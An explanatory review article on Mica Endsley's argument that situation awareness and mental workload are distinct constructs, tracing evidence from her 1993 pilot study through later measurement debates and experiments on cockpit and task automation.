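# Mica Endsley on situation awareness and mental workload as separate constructs

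## Endsley's argument and its four cases

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's understanding of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Both ideas belong to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of their early use was in aviation. Mica Endsley, an American engineer and human factors researcher, has argued since 1993 that the two are distinct and can vary separately. On her account, a busy pilot can have good or poor SA, and so can a pilot with little to do.

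The question had practical importance when Endsley began studying it. During the 1980s airlines introduced "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replaced many of the dials and automation took over much of the flying. One pilot, quoted in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990), said of the older cockpits that "the workload was high but you were always aware" of events. The new ones removed much of the hands-on work but left crews with a different difficulty, overseeing the automation. The pilot's remark suggests that lower workload does not reliably bring better awareness. In the early 1990s the US Air Force's Chief of Staff, General McPeak, also raised concerns about SA, and the service's Armstrong Laboratory formed a research team in response. Endsley was studying fighter cockpits in these years. She later became president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics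 Society, and the publication list of her research company, SA Technologies, includes her 2019 testimony to the US House of Representatives on the Boeing 737 Max crashes.

### What the two terms mean

Researchers used the term SA widely before they agreed on what it meant. Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues reviewed more than 200 articles for *Situation Awareness* (1994), a volume of papers and an annotated bibliography for the Armstrong team. In the opening paper, Dominguez listed fifteen competing definitions in a table. Some authors meant an ability that a pilot has or lacks, while others meant a state that the same pilot may reach on one flight and lose on the next. Dominguez remarked that workload research had the same problem, and that if SA researchers ever agreed on a definition, this would at least show that their subject was not workload.

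Endsley has kept to her 1988 definition of SA, which has three levels: perception, or noticing what is present in one's surroundings; comprehension, or understanding what it means; and projection, or anticipating what it will do next. For example, an airline captain is descending at night toward an airport while a thunderstorm drifts toward the approach path. At Level 1, she notices the storm on the weather radar, the fuel remaining, and the aircraft's height and speed. At Level 2, she understands that the storm lies close to her path and that the fuel allows only one short delay. At Level 3, she projects that the storm will reach the approach before she does, so she knows to ask for another runway now.

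SA in this sense is a state of knowledge, and Endsley separates it from what the captain does with it. Vidulich and colleagues summarise her work as treating SA as an input to decision making, not part of the decision itself. SA is also distinct from performance. In a 1990 study of simulated air combat, Endsley found that pilots with low SA did not always perform poorly, possibly because those who knew their SA was low flew more conservatively.

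In the same cockpit, workload is how much of the captain's capacity goes to flying, talking on the radio and running checklists. It differs from taskload, the objective demand of the job. Ten radio calls in five minutes are the same taskload for everyone, but they may take all of a new captain's attention and little of an experienced one's.

Workload concerns how much attention a situation demands, and SA concerns what a person knows about it. One can check whether the captain's belief about the storm is true, but her workload can only be high or low. Both are constructs, psychological quantities that researchers infer from measurements because nobody can observe them directly. Measures of workload and measures of SA might therefore reflect the same quantity under two names.

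### From the 1993 paper to the four cases

Endsley already treated workload and situation awareness as separate in 1987, when she proposed that evaluations of expert systems for the cockpit should measure both, along with performance and acceptance. She argued explicitly for the distinction in a paper for the 1993 International Symposium on Aviation Psychology, "Situation awareness and workload: Flip sides of the same coin". Vidulich and colleagues quote her as writing that the two, "although inter-related, are hypothesized to be essentially independent constructs".

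Endsley allowed that SA and workload are related. Finding out what is going on takes mental work, so in many settings a person who puts in more effort will know more. But the relation is unreliable. Someone in a familiar, well-understood environment may have excellent SA with almost no effort, while someone else may work hard to understand a situation and fail.

To test the hypothesis, Endsley had six experienced former military pilots fly simulated air combat. They rated their workload using the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT). She measured their situation awareness (SA) with her own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays, asks questions about the situation and scores the answers against the truth. Overall, she found no correlation between the two sets of scores and concluded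 that the data supported treating SA and workload as independent. Two of the pilots, however, had lower SA when their workload was higher.

That is weak evidence for a general claim. A third of the pilots departed from the overall pattern, and failing to detect a correlation in a group this small does not show that there is none. Endsley also argued that if SA and workload are separate, a scale that mixes them will give misleading results. In a rival method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate the demand on their attention, their supply of attention and their understanding. The SART score is understanding minus the excess of demand over supply. A pilot's score can therefore rise because the flight became easier, even if the pilot understands it no better.

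Two years later, in the *Human Factors* article "Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems", Endsley listed the possible combinations as four numbered cases, each with its own cause. The descending airliner can illustrate all four.

Low SA with low workload comes from inattention, poor vigilance or low motivation. For example, the autopilot is flying a quiet descent, and the captain has stopped looking at the radar. She does not know about the storm and is making no effort to find out. Her ignorance may also be keeping her workload down, since she is not dealing with a problem she has not noticed.

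Low SA can occur with high workload in two ways. First, information and tasks may arrive faster than the captain can handle them. While she answers the controller, deals with a fault in the cabin and reconfigures the aircraft, she attends to only part of what matters. Second, she may have time to study the storm and work hard at it, but misread the radar and conclude that the weather is moving away. Her effort has then left her confident in a wrong picture, and giving her fewer tasks would not necessarily correct it.

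Well-presented information produces high SA with low workload, which Endsley treats as the ideal. Suppose a display shows the storm's expected track and marks where it will cross the planned flight path. The captain reaches Level 3 at a glance because the display integrates information she would otherwise have to combine in her head.

When SA and workload are both high, the operator works hard to understand the situation and succeeds. The captain has only raw radar returns and other crews' radio reports, but she correctly works out the storm's movement herself and keeps updating her picture of it as she flies. The pilot who remembered working hard in the old cockpits and always knowing what was happening was describing this condition.

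Crews in two different cockpits can be equally busy while one understands the flight much better than the other, so a designer cannot judge a crew's understanding from a workload questionnaire alone. The remedy also depends on the case. An overloaded captain needs fewer tasks or better displays, while one who has stopped paying attention may need more to do.

Endsley argues that SA and workload vary independently over a wide range, but not once demands exceed a person's capacity. Attention is finite, and in a theoretical paper of 1994 she observed that when a person reaches the limit, better awareness of some elements may reduce awareness of others. In the 1995 article she therefore expects workload to damage SA only beyond that limit. A captain can get busier without becoming less informed until she reaches her capacity, but after that she has to drop something and may lose track of the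 storm.

In her 1995 article, Endsley is less consistent about how firmly she had established even this. She writes that her 1993 paper "demonstrated" the independence of SA and workload, but she also lists that independence among the article's hypotheses for testing. "Hypothesis" is the better description, because the evidence was the absence of a correlation in data from six pilots.

### Distinct or independent

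Other researchers quickly adopted the separation, though often in a weaker form. The US Federal Aviation Administration report *Situation Awareness as a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (1999) cites the 1993 paper for the statement that most researchers recognise SA as a construct "distinct from workload". This is a weaker claim than independence. Two constructs are distinct if they are not the same thing under different names, but they are independent only if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Height and weight, for example, are distinct but not independent, since tall people tend to be heavier.

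The fact that all four combinations occur does not establish that SA and workload are independent. Suppose an experimenter records both on 100 trials and splits the trials at the median of each measure into high and low halves. If the two are independent, about 25 trials land in each of the four cells. Now suppose instead that they have a fairly strong negative correlation of −0.5 and that the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve). The share of trials in each of the two matching cells, high-high and low-low, is then 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π), where *r* is the correlation. With *r* = −0.5, that share is one sixth, or about 17 trials.

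| Correlation of SA with workload | High SA, high workload | Low SA, low workload | High SA, low workload | Low SA, high workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| −0.5 | 17 | 17 | 33 | 33 |
| −0.9 | 7 | 7 | 43 | 43 |

At a correlation of −0.5, all four cells still contain many trials, but knowing that a trial had high workload lowers the chance that SA was also high from one in two to one in three. Even at −0.9, seven trials in a hundred combine high workload with high SA. Only a perfect negative correlation would leave no trials in which the two are both high or both low.

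Trials in all four cells are therefore evidence that situation awareness and workload are distinct, but they leave open whether the two are independent. They do not prove distinctness, because measurement error would scatter some trials into the "wrong" cells even if both instruments measured a single thing. Endsley's list is a stronger argument than the filled cells alone because she gives each case a cause that an experimenter could deliberately produce, by improving a display or giving the operator nothing to do.

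Another weakness of the 1993 test is that a correlation coefficient measures only straight-line trends. Two of Endsley's own cases describe SA failing at opposite ends of the workload scale, through inattention when there is too little to do and through overload when there is too much. If SA is poor at both extremes and good in the middle, the correlation over the whole range can be zero even though workload and SA are strongly related.

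### Rival accounts of the connection

In 1995 K. C. Hendy, of Canada's Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine, asked whether SA and workload were "birds of a feather" and answered that they were closer to parts of one bird. Hendy wanted to supply a mechanism, which the field lacked. In Hendy's model, workload results from time pressure, which is the time a person needs to process the information for a decision divided by the time available before acting on it. If the captain needs 40 seconds to work out a new route and has 50, the ratio is 0.8 and she can manage. If a call from the controller cuts the available time to 30 seconds, the ratio rises to about 1.3, and she must either consider less information or postpone the decision.

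In this account, SA is the part of a person's mental model, the internal picture that guides action, that changes from moment to moment. Building it takes spare capacity, which time pressure reduces. Whether hard work helps or harms SA then depends on what the work is about. When the captain is busy tracking the storm, her effort goes into the knowledge that counts as SA, so high workload accompanies good SA. If she is busy with the cabin fault instead, the same amount of effort leaves less capacity for building SA. Hendy concluded that the two measures were likely to dissociate, meaning that they would not move together when one might expect them to.

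Situation awareness and workload are also connected over time, which a list of four combinations leaves out. Building a good picture of the situation takes mental capacity, but it leaves the captain with less to work out when the decision arrives, so effort now can lower her workload ten minutes later. An experimenter who correlates the two at a single moment may miss this.

Hendy called SA and workload "two independent aspects of human information processing" but also "totally bound together". The two phrases are compatible only if "independent" means that they are distinct parts of a mechanism. Like Endsley, Hendy advised measuring the two separately, and Hendy's own small experiment gave a reason to do so. Ten people ran a simulated air traffic control task and then filled in SART and the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate their own workload. Most of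 the SART scales followed task demand, as the workload ratings did. Hendy cautioned that this compared two questionnaires, and that SART's overlap with workload did not prove that SA itself overlaps with it.

Michael Vidulich, the first editor of the Air Force volume, and the psychologist Pamela Tsang give more weight than Endsley does to the connection between workload and SA. They describe workload in terms of the demands on attention and SA in terms of the information held in memory, which is close to Endsley's division. But both draw on many of the same mental processes, so they compete. When the captain gives more attention to flying, she has less left for interpreting the weather. They also support each other, since she can improve her picture by working harder, for instance by checking the radar more often. Skill affects both, since the same descent will typically load a novice more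 heavily than an expert and leave the novice knowing less. A study that pools novices and experts could therefore find a strong negative correlation between SA and workload even if neither directly affected the other.

Vidulich and Tsang give this as the reason to use both measures. They imagine an automated aid that adjusts to its operator. One operator is looking in the right places but is overloaded, while another has spare capacity but is looking in the wrong places. Their performance may be identical at that moment, but they need different help.

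*Situation Awareness and Workload in Aviation*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes a narrower link between SA and workload. It divides SA into awareness of space, of the aircraft's systems and of tasks, and connects task awareness to workload through task management, which means deciding what to attend to when competing demands exceed a pilot's resources. If so, workload should be more closely tied to some kinds of knowledge than to others. For example, a captain may know exactly where she is but have lost track of which checklist she was halfway through.

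None of these writers treats SA and workload as the same thing, but they disagree with Endsley about how often and how predictably the two affect each other below the point of overload. Her recent work has moved closer to their view. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found an overall inverse correlation between the two in a task with unmanned vehicles.

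### The folk-model objection

A more radical criticism denies that either construct is scientific, in which case the question of their independence hardly arises. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this criticism in 2002, and Dekker and Hollnagel developed it in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They define a folk model as an everyday notion expressed in technical terms. It replaces one label with another without breaking the phenomenon into measurable parts, and no observation can refute it. After an accident, for example, an investigator might conclude that the captain flew into a storm because she had lost SA, when the only evidence that she had lost it is that she flew into the storm. This circular reasoning has consequences for practitioners, who now face the accusation of "losing situation awareness" in inquests and court cases.

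Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending SA and workload together with a third construct, trust in automation. They pointed to many experiments in which researchers had measured these constructs through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, with computer models in support. They rejected the charge that the constructs are unfalsifiable and insisted that each is distinct from performance. This distinction answers the charge of circularity, because SA can be measured separately from performance. If an experimenter stops the simulation and asks the captain where the storm is, her answer is right or wrong regardless of how the flight turns out.

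The reply works best for SA measured in this way, against a known truth. It works less well for SA that an investigator infers from a crash, where Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint is still persuasive. The reply also doesn't decide between Endsley and her rivals, because two things that researchers can measure well may still be closely related. Researchers can learn how closely SA and workload are related only by measuring both in the same people at the same time.

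## Studies that measured awareness and workload together

To measure SA and workload together, researchers need at least one instrument for each. They have several of each to choose from, and their choice affects the correlation they find.

### Four instruments

SAGAT, the freeze-and-question method Endsley used in 1993, tests a person's knowledge directly. One question is what altitude the aircraft is flying at. The simulator holds the true value, so the size of any error is known. The questions cover everything the operator needs to know for the job, at all three levels of SA, so nobody can prepare for particular ones. Endsley described the method in a conference volume, Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995).

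In *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen list the usual criticisms of SAGAT. The freezes interrupt the task, and the questions may test memory more than SA and may alert pilots to information they had not thought to follow. Endsley had already studied the effect of the interruptions with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions the simulation froze, in a third the pilots only expected that it might, and in the rest they knew it would not. Neither their kills nor their losses differed significantly between these conditions, though with only six pilots a small effect could have gone undetected.

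Another difficulty is that the same fact may matter at one moment and not at the next. *Situation Awareness and Workload Measures for SAFOR* (De Maio and Hart, 1999) discusses a simulated combat patrol in which Endsley asked pilots for their altitude. Some answers were accurate and others were wrong by more than 20,000 feet. A pilot circling on patrol has to hold a constant altitude and watches the altimeter continually, but once the fight starts, the exact altitude matters little. The fight is probably also the busier phase. Badly chosen questions could therefore make SA appear to fall as workload rises, when the pilot has only stopped tracking something unimportant.

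In SART, people rate ten items after a trial, such as how complex the situation was and how familiar it seemed. The trial does not have to be frozen, so SART suits short trials, but people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1998 comparison of SART and SAGAT that Endsley co-wrote. In that comparison, SAGAT captured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely related to their confidence and their view of their own performance.

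NASA-TLX is the most common workload questionnaire. It grew out of a research programme described in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, in which Hart and Staveland reviewed ratings from 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. The questionnaire's six items include mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. People usually fill it in after the task, and Harris and colleagues warn that the answers may then describe either the average workload or its peaks.

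A secondary task measures workload through performance rather than opinion. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, people monitored and refuelled a simulated fleet of three, five or seven unmanned aircraft, and pressed a foot pedal whenever they felt a buzzer. A slower response suggests that managing the aircraft leaves less spare capacity. Unlike a questionnaire at the end of a trial, this kind of measure can track changes during it.

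None of these instruments is exact. In the 1995 volume, Gary Reid, who worked on workload measurement for the US Air Force, described a person who did a laboratory task on a Friday and again the following Monday. The person had spent the weekend ill in bed, and their score on SWAT, the workload scale used in Endsley's 1993 experiment, was much higher on Monday. Reid pointed out that a sceptic would call the Monday score biased, while a believer would say the task really had been harder work that day.

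Random error of this sort pulls correlations toward zero. If SA and workload truly correlate at −0.5, and each instrument has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in its scores is real, the expected correlation between the scores is −0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.7), or −0.35. An experimenter with few participants could easily miss it. This is a further reason to doubt that the failure to find a correlation in 1993 showed that SA and workload are independent. Endsley's 1995 paper on SAGAT lists that experiment among the method's uses but does not give the correlations.

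### The workload inside SART

A questionnaire can also create a correlation between awareness and workload that has little to do with what people know. The SART score is understanding minus the amount by which demand for attention exceeds supply, and the demand items resemble those in NASA-TLX. A harder task can therefore lower the SART score and raise rated workload even if understanding does not change.

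Two flight-simulator experiments with inexperienced pilots show how large this effect can be. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, adding a second task lowered the average SART score from 21.5 to 18.0. Demand rose by 4.4 points and supply by 1.6, which together account for 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost. By subtraction, understanding fell by about 0.7, just short of statistical significance. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* compared easy flights with difficult ones and found almost the same pattern. SART fell by 3.4 points on the difficult flights, and demand and supply accounted for 3.1 of them. The pilots in both experiments mostly reported that the flying was harder, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that they had lost track of the situation.

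Braarud (2021), in *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, examined the overlap between SART and NASA-TLX in ratings from licensed control-room operators. The study used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues report that SART's demand and supply fell into the same group as NASA-TLX's mental demand, time pressure and effort, while SART's understanding formed a separate group.

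This result supports Endsley's complaint that SART mixes SA with workload. It also partly supports her distinction between them, because the part of SART that concerns knowledge did not merge with the workload items. But it does not show that SA and workload are independent, since separate factors can still be correlated. The operators also rated their own understanding, and those ratings may differ from what they actually understood.

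### Endsley's 2024 experiment

Three decades after the first experiment, Endsley and colleagues tested the relationship again. Participants controlled unmanned vehicles carrying out an inspection for space station operations. This time the researchers measured workload in two ways, using the participants' own ratings and a secondary task. SA decreased by about 20% as workload increased.

The relationship between SA and workload varied a great deal from person to person, which the researchers had not expected. SA correlated with only one of the two workload measures in half of the participants, with neither in 30%, and with both in 20%.

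SA and workload were therefore not independent on this task. The result counts against the wording of the 1993 paper, but not against the claim that the two are distinct. Endsley could still argue, as she did later, that workload harms SA only once it exceeds a person's capacity. People reach that limit at different points, so the same task might overload one participant but not another, which would explain some of the variation. To test this, an experimenter would first have to establish each person's limit without using the SA scores.

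For some participants, SA correlated with only one measure of workload. If ratings and secondary tasks accurately measured the same thing, SA should correlate with both or with neither. A rating usually summarizes a whole trial afterward, while a secondary task measures spare capacity at particular moments, so someone could feel hard-pressed throughout and still respond promptly to each signal. Researchers who ask whether SA is related to workload therefore need to specify which measure of workload they mean.

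Some of the 30% who showed no correlation may have had one that the experiment didn't detect, because each person's correlation was calculated from that person's data alone. If someone completes ten trials, for example, the correlation has to reach about 0.63 in size to be significant at the 5% level. A person whose true correlation is −0.5 would fall short of that about seven times in ten. In 1993 only two of the six pilots showed a correlation, compared with 70% of participants in 2024, but the later experiment had two workload measures and so two chances to find one.

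### Different tasks, different people, different displays

Other researchers have also found that SA fell as workload rose. In *Study on Situation Awareness under Different Mental Workloads* (2020), 24 people worked at three levels of workload on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer task that imitates several cockpit jobs at once. Their scores on SAGAT and on a three-part version of SART both fell significantly as workload increased, and both had a medium negative correlation with NASA-TLX. The SAGAT result is more persuasive because SAGAT scores, unlike SART scores, don't include a rating of demand.

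Even so, task difficulty may account for much of that correlation. A harder version of the task gives people more to keep track of and also makes them feel busier. Pooling easy and hard trials would then produce a negative correlation even if people who felt busier knew just as much as others doing the same version.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, had thirty people do a display-monitoring task with separate stages for perception, comprehension and projection. They compared people who rated their workload higher with those who rated it lower, rather than varying the workload themselves. The group that reported higher workload had lower SART scores, was less accurate in the comprehension stage and made larger errors in the projection stage. The comprehension and projection results are task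 scores, so they cannot come from SART's formula.

In this experiment, people who felt a higher workload were less aware of the situation, but this does not show that reducing their workload would have helped them. Differences in skill probably caused both, as in Vidulich and Tsang's comparison of experts and novices.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment, at Cranfield University in England, varied both the task and the display. Eighteen people watched simulated autonomous vehicles while up to three other vehicles converged on them, then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order. The hazards could come from eight positions around a car, or from 14 positions at three heights around a drone. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to indicate direction, or both. They completed SART and NASA-TLX after every trial.

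| Scene | Display | SART score | Demand (per item) | Understanding (per item) | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Screens | 21.28 | 3.90 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| Ground | Vest | 23.69 | 3.46 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Ground | Both | 25.45 | 3.70 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Aerial | Screens | 15.98 | 5.76 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| Aerial | Vest | 21.52 | 4.67 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| Aerial | Both | 21.52 | 5.26 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

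Moving from the ground to the air lowered SART scores and raised workload. Adding vibration raised SART scores with no significant change in workload. On the same measures, the same people showed an inverse relationship between SA and workload when the scene changed and hardly any relationship when the display changed. The vibration result fits Endsley's argument that good presentation can improve SA without extra effort. Together, the results suggest that there is no single correlation between SA and workload, since the relationship depends on what the experimenter varies.

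The total SART scores make the benefit of vibration look clearer than it is. In the aerial scenes, the vest alone raised the score by 5.5 points compared with screens alone, but about 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand and only about 2 from higher ratings of understanding. The evidence is stronger for the two displays together, the only arrangement that significantly improved understanding over screens alone. Workload stayed steady, but this doesn't prove that vibration adds none. Wang and colleagues calculated that the experiment had only about a 39% chance of detecting a workload effect of the size they observed.

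NASA-TLX workload also correlated with SART demand in all six conditions, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.90. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a stable link between SA and workload. Braarud's analysis suggests a simpler explanation, that both questionnaires largely measured how demanding participants found the task. The correlations do not show whether participants who felt busier knew less about the approaching vehicles. The participants' spoken reports could have helped show this, since each was either right or wrong, but Wang and colleagues used SART to measure SA.

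### When poor awareness keeps workload low

In all these experiments SA either fell as workload rose or showed no clear relationship with it. In a 2019 study of simulated air combat, however, Mansikka and colleagues found that pilots who had a poor grasp of the tactical situation showed low workload as well as low performance. Harris and colleagues explain that people put in the effort they think a task needs, which may be less than it does need. These pilots did not know enough about the situation to realise they should be working harder.

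Conversely, a pilot who works harder than the situation seems to require may have high workload and good SA, and may later perform better. A group with both kinds of pilot would produce a positive correlation between workload and SA.

An observed correlation between SA and workload is hard to interpret. Heavy workload may reduce SA, but poor SA may also create workload, as when the captain from the earlier example overlooks the storm and has to replan in a hurry. If a group includes some pilots who are overloaded and others who don't realise they should be busy, the negative and positive relationships may cancel out. The overall correlation could then be close to zero even though SA and workload strongly affect each other in every pilot.

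Experiments that assign people to easier and harder tasks partly solve this problem. If SA is worse on the harder task, the difference in taskload caused it. But an experimenter cannot assign a level of experienced workload, only a task that tends to produce it, so the harder task may have reduced SA either by overloading people or by giving them more to know.

### Workloads outside the range tested

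A correlation also describes only the range of workloads tested. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes the relationship between workload and performance as an inverted U, in which people do best at moderate workload and make more errors when they are bored or overloaded. If SA follows a similar curve, an experiment that runs from moderate to heavy workload will produce a negative correlation between workload and SA, and one that runs from very light to moderate workload will produce a positive one.

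Most of the experiments above made a task harder but did not test what happens when people have almost nothing to do. Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, tested both in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025). Participants did the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at three levels of difficulty, and in another condition they only monitored automation. The researchers measured SA with SAGAT and workload with NASA-TLX, and recorded brain activity from 29 participants with scalp electrodes. An engagement index calculated from these recordings predicted SA even after the researchers controlled for workload, task difficulty and performance. Workload therefore did not explain all of the variation in SA, which is further evidence that the two are distinct.

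Participants' SA scores were about half as high when they only monitored the automation as when they did the task themselves. In the 2020 experiment, which used the same task battery, SA was best when workload was lowest, a trend that would suggest higher SA during monitoring. However, monitoring may not feel like light work, because watching for rare events can be tiring. The comparison therefore shows that people can know much less when they have less to do, but it does not establish that low experienced workload was the reason.

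## Experiments on automation

Automating a task, unlike making it harder, can change how much people have to do without changing how much there is to know. For example, one group can handle simulated air traffic by hand while a computer does most of the work for another group that sees the same aircraft on the same screen. If situation awareness and workload were a single quantity, changing the computer's share of the work could not affect one without affecting the other.

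Experimenters still have to measure workload, because automation does not always reduce it. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, Endsley cited findings that pilots reported the same workload or more with automation in the critical phases of flight, that turning automation on at a busy moment added to the work, and that people who only monitored a system rated their workload as high.

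### Three routes to lost awareness

People who supervise automation tend to notice failures later, and take over less well, than people who were controlling the system themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The loop is the cycle of observing a system, acting on it and seeing the result. The problem arises partly because manual skills fade without practice and partly because people lose situation awareness. Endsley gives three causes for this loss of awareness.

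One effect of automation is that people monitor less carefully. They are poor at waiting for rare events, and their vigilance drops over a long watch. Complacency makes this worse, since an operator sees little reason to check a machine that has always worked. A captain whose autopilot has flown hundreds of uneventful descents may hardly look at the weather radar.

An operator can also keep watching but understand less, because following a decision takes less thought than making one. A captain who plans her own route around a storm has to work out how fast the storm is moving and how much fuel the detour needs. If she accepts a route proposed by the flight computer, she may see the same figures without combining them. Endsley describes this as a shift from active to passive processing.

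Finally, automation can change or remove the feedback an operator gets. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradual engine failure over the Pacific. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to one side much earlier.

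These causes affect workload differently. Passive processing saves effort, so it should lower both workload and SA. Someone straining to stay alert in front of a dull screen may have low SA and high workload. Missing feedback may not change workload until something unexpected happens.

### Lost understanding in a navigation task

Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to find out which cause mattered most in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends a choice. At the five levels of control, participants decided alone, decided with the program's advice, approved its choice before it acted, could veto its choice, or had no part in the decision. The program then failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

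After the failure, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had been deciding manually. They also had lower SA, though intermediate levels of control reduced this loss. Participants still knew the basic facts (Level 1) but had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant (Level 2, comprehension). This suggests passive processing, because people who had stopped watching would have missed the facts as well.

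The experiment is good evidence that automation can reduce understanding. But its main results concern situation awareness and recovery, so it does not show that automation lowers workload and situation awareness at the same time.

### Ten ways to divide the work

Endsley and David Kaber, an industrial engineer, then drew up a more detailed scale of levels of automation. It divides a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns each function to the person, the computer or both.

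Endsley and Kaber tested the scale in an experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Their 1997 paper appears to describe the same experiment. The last column of the table shows how well participants answered SAGAT's comprehension questions at each level of automation.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing | Comprehension |
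|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person | Lower |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both | Lower |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both | Lower |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | Higher |
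| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |

Thirty students watched coloured boxes move toward the centre of a screen at different speeds. They gained points for eliminating a box before it arrived and lost points for each one that reached the centre. There were always more boxes than they could eliminate. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions.

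Participants had lower workload and higher SA when the computer helped to select among options or selected alone. This counts against a simple trade-off in which automation reduces workload but also lowers SA. SA improved significantly only in comprehension, not in perception or projection.

The result also fits poorly with Endsley's account of passive processing. Participants under full automation had the least to do, yet they understood the task better than those in manual control. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to taskload, because people who selected boxes themselves had less time to look at the rest. This is plausible because the task always contained more work than anyone could finish. The ten-minute trials also left little time for boredom or complacency to develop. When Festa and colleagues tested people on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, those who only monitored the automation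 had much lower SA.

The comparison is based on only 60 SAGAT trials, two for each of the 30 students, which is six per level if the experimenters spread them evenly.

Participants were slowest to recover from failures after batch processing and automated decision making, the two levels at which they lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Automated decision making was also one of the levels with the best comprehension, so good SA did not guarantee a quick recovery. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these participants were thinking about the boxes they planned to deal with next and neglected the current one. But the freezes and the failures took place in separate trials, so the SAGAT scores do not measure what participants knew when the automation failed.

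### Changing the level or the time

In a later experiment, Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both the level of automation and how long it was on. They used adaptive automation, in which control passes between person and machine during a task. Participants did a dynamic control task while watching a gauge, a secondary task used to measure workload. The automation worked at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60% of the time. They compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation describing an experiment of the same design, reports thirty participants.

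The level of automation mainly affected SA, while the share of time under automation mainly affected workload. Intermediate levels gave participants higher SA without reducing their workload. With more automated time, participants' workload ratings changed and they monitored the gauge better, which suggests they had more spare capacity. Their SA, however, changed little.

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one change affects the first measure but hardly the second, and another change does the reverse. It is stronger evidence that SA and workload are distinct than Endsley's failure to find a correlation in 1993, because an unreliable questionnaire could produce a zero correlation, whereas here both measures responded to at least one change. It would be hard to explain why they responded to different changes if both reflected a single quantity.

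The experiment does not show that situation awareness and workload are independent in general. With thirty participants, the researchers could have missed small effects. In the 1999 experiment, a single change in the automation affected both, in opposite directions.

### What the pooled experiments show

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, although the workload pattern was weaker. Situation awareness and performance after the automation failed tended to get worse. These declines were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

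This is the best general evidence that automation can lower workload and SA together. But the meta-analysis summarised effects by their statistical significance, which depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. It is therefore better evidence of the direction of the pattern than of how much SA people lose.

Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for the same trade-offs in realistic simulations of nuclear plant control and did not find them (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested their claim about failures. The dispute leaves it uncertain how far results from simple laboratory tasks apply to professionals who know their systems well.

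Endsley also expects better and more reliable automation to make its operator less likely to know what matters and to be able to take over, which *Situation awareness and the future of automation* calls the "automation conundrum". An experiment in which the automation fails several times an hour may therefore underestimate the loss of situation awareness, because participants soon learn to keep checking.

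### Which part of the job to automate

Endsley argues that automation that gathers and integrates data can raise SA and lower workload together, while automation that makes decisions or takes over active control tends to reduce SA. The boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found supports this distinction. The 1999 experiment does not fit it well, because SA was higher when the computer made the selection.

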